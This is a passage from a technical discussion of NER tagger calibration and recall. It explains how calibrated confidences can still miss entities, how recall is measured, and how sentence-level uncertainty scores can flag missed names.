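A tagger's confidences can be perfectly calibrated on the names it returns even if it misses half the names in a text. For example, if it returns 100 names at a confidence of 0.90, 90 of them are right, and the text contains 180 names, its recall is only 50%. None of the methods above gives a probability to a name that the tagger never considered as a candidate.

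Scoring all possible spans doesn't solve this. The better of the two models in *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* had an ECE near zero over all candidate spans, but it gave only 62% of the true entities a probability above 0.5. A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore miss the other 38%. The second model gave 41% of the true entities a probability above 0.5.

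Recall therefore needs to be measured separately, as the share of annotated names that the tagger found exactly. Annotators should mark the text from scratch, because people who start from a model's output tend to accept it. For this reason, *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* treats its panel's agreement with the corrected labels as an upper bound. With 200 annotated names and a recall of 90%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way.

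Sentence-level scores can catch some of the names a model misses. Kotte counts a sentence as wrong if any name is missing, and the risk score covers every word, including those labelled O, so an uncertain O label can send the sentence to a reviewer. For sentences with no predicted names, the financial study uses the length-normalised probability of the whole label sequence.

Both approaches depend on the tagger being unsure about the entities it misses. In one CoNLL-2003 sentence about a computer centre that offered "Internet" services, the annotators marked "Internet" as a miscellaneous name. Zhang and colleagues' softmax model labelled it a non-entity with 99.9% confidence, and E-NER made the same mistake with 42% confidence. A reviewer who checked the least certain sentences might have caught E-NER's mistake, but probably not the softmax model's.
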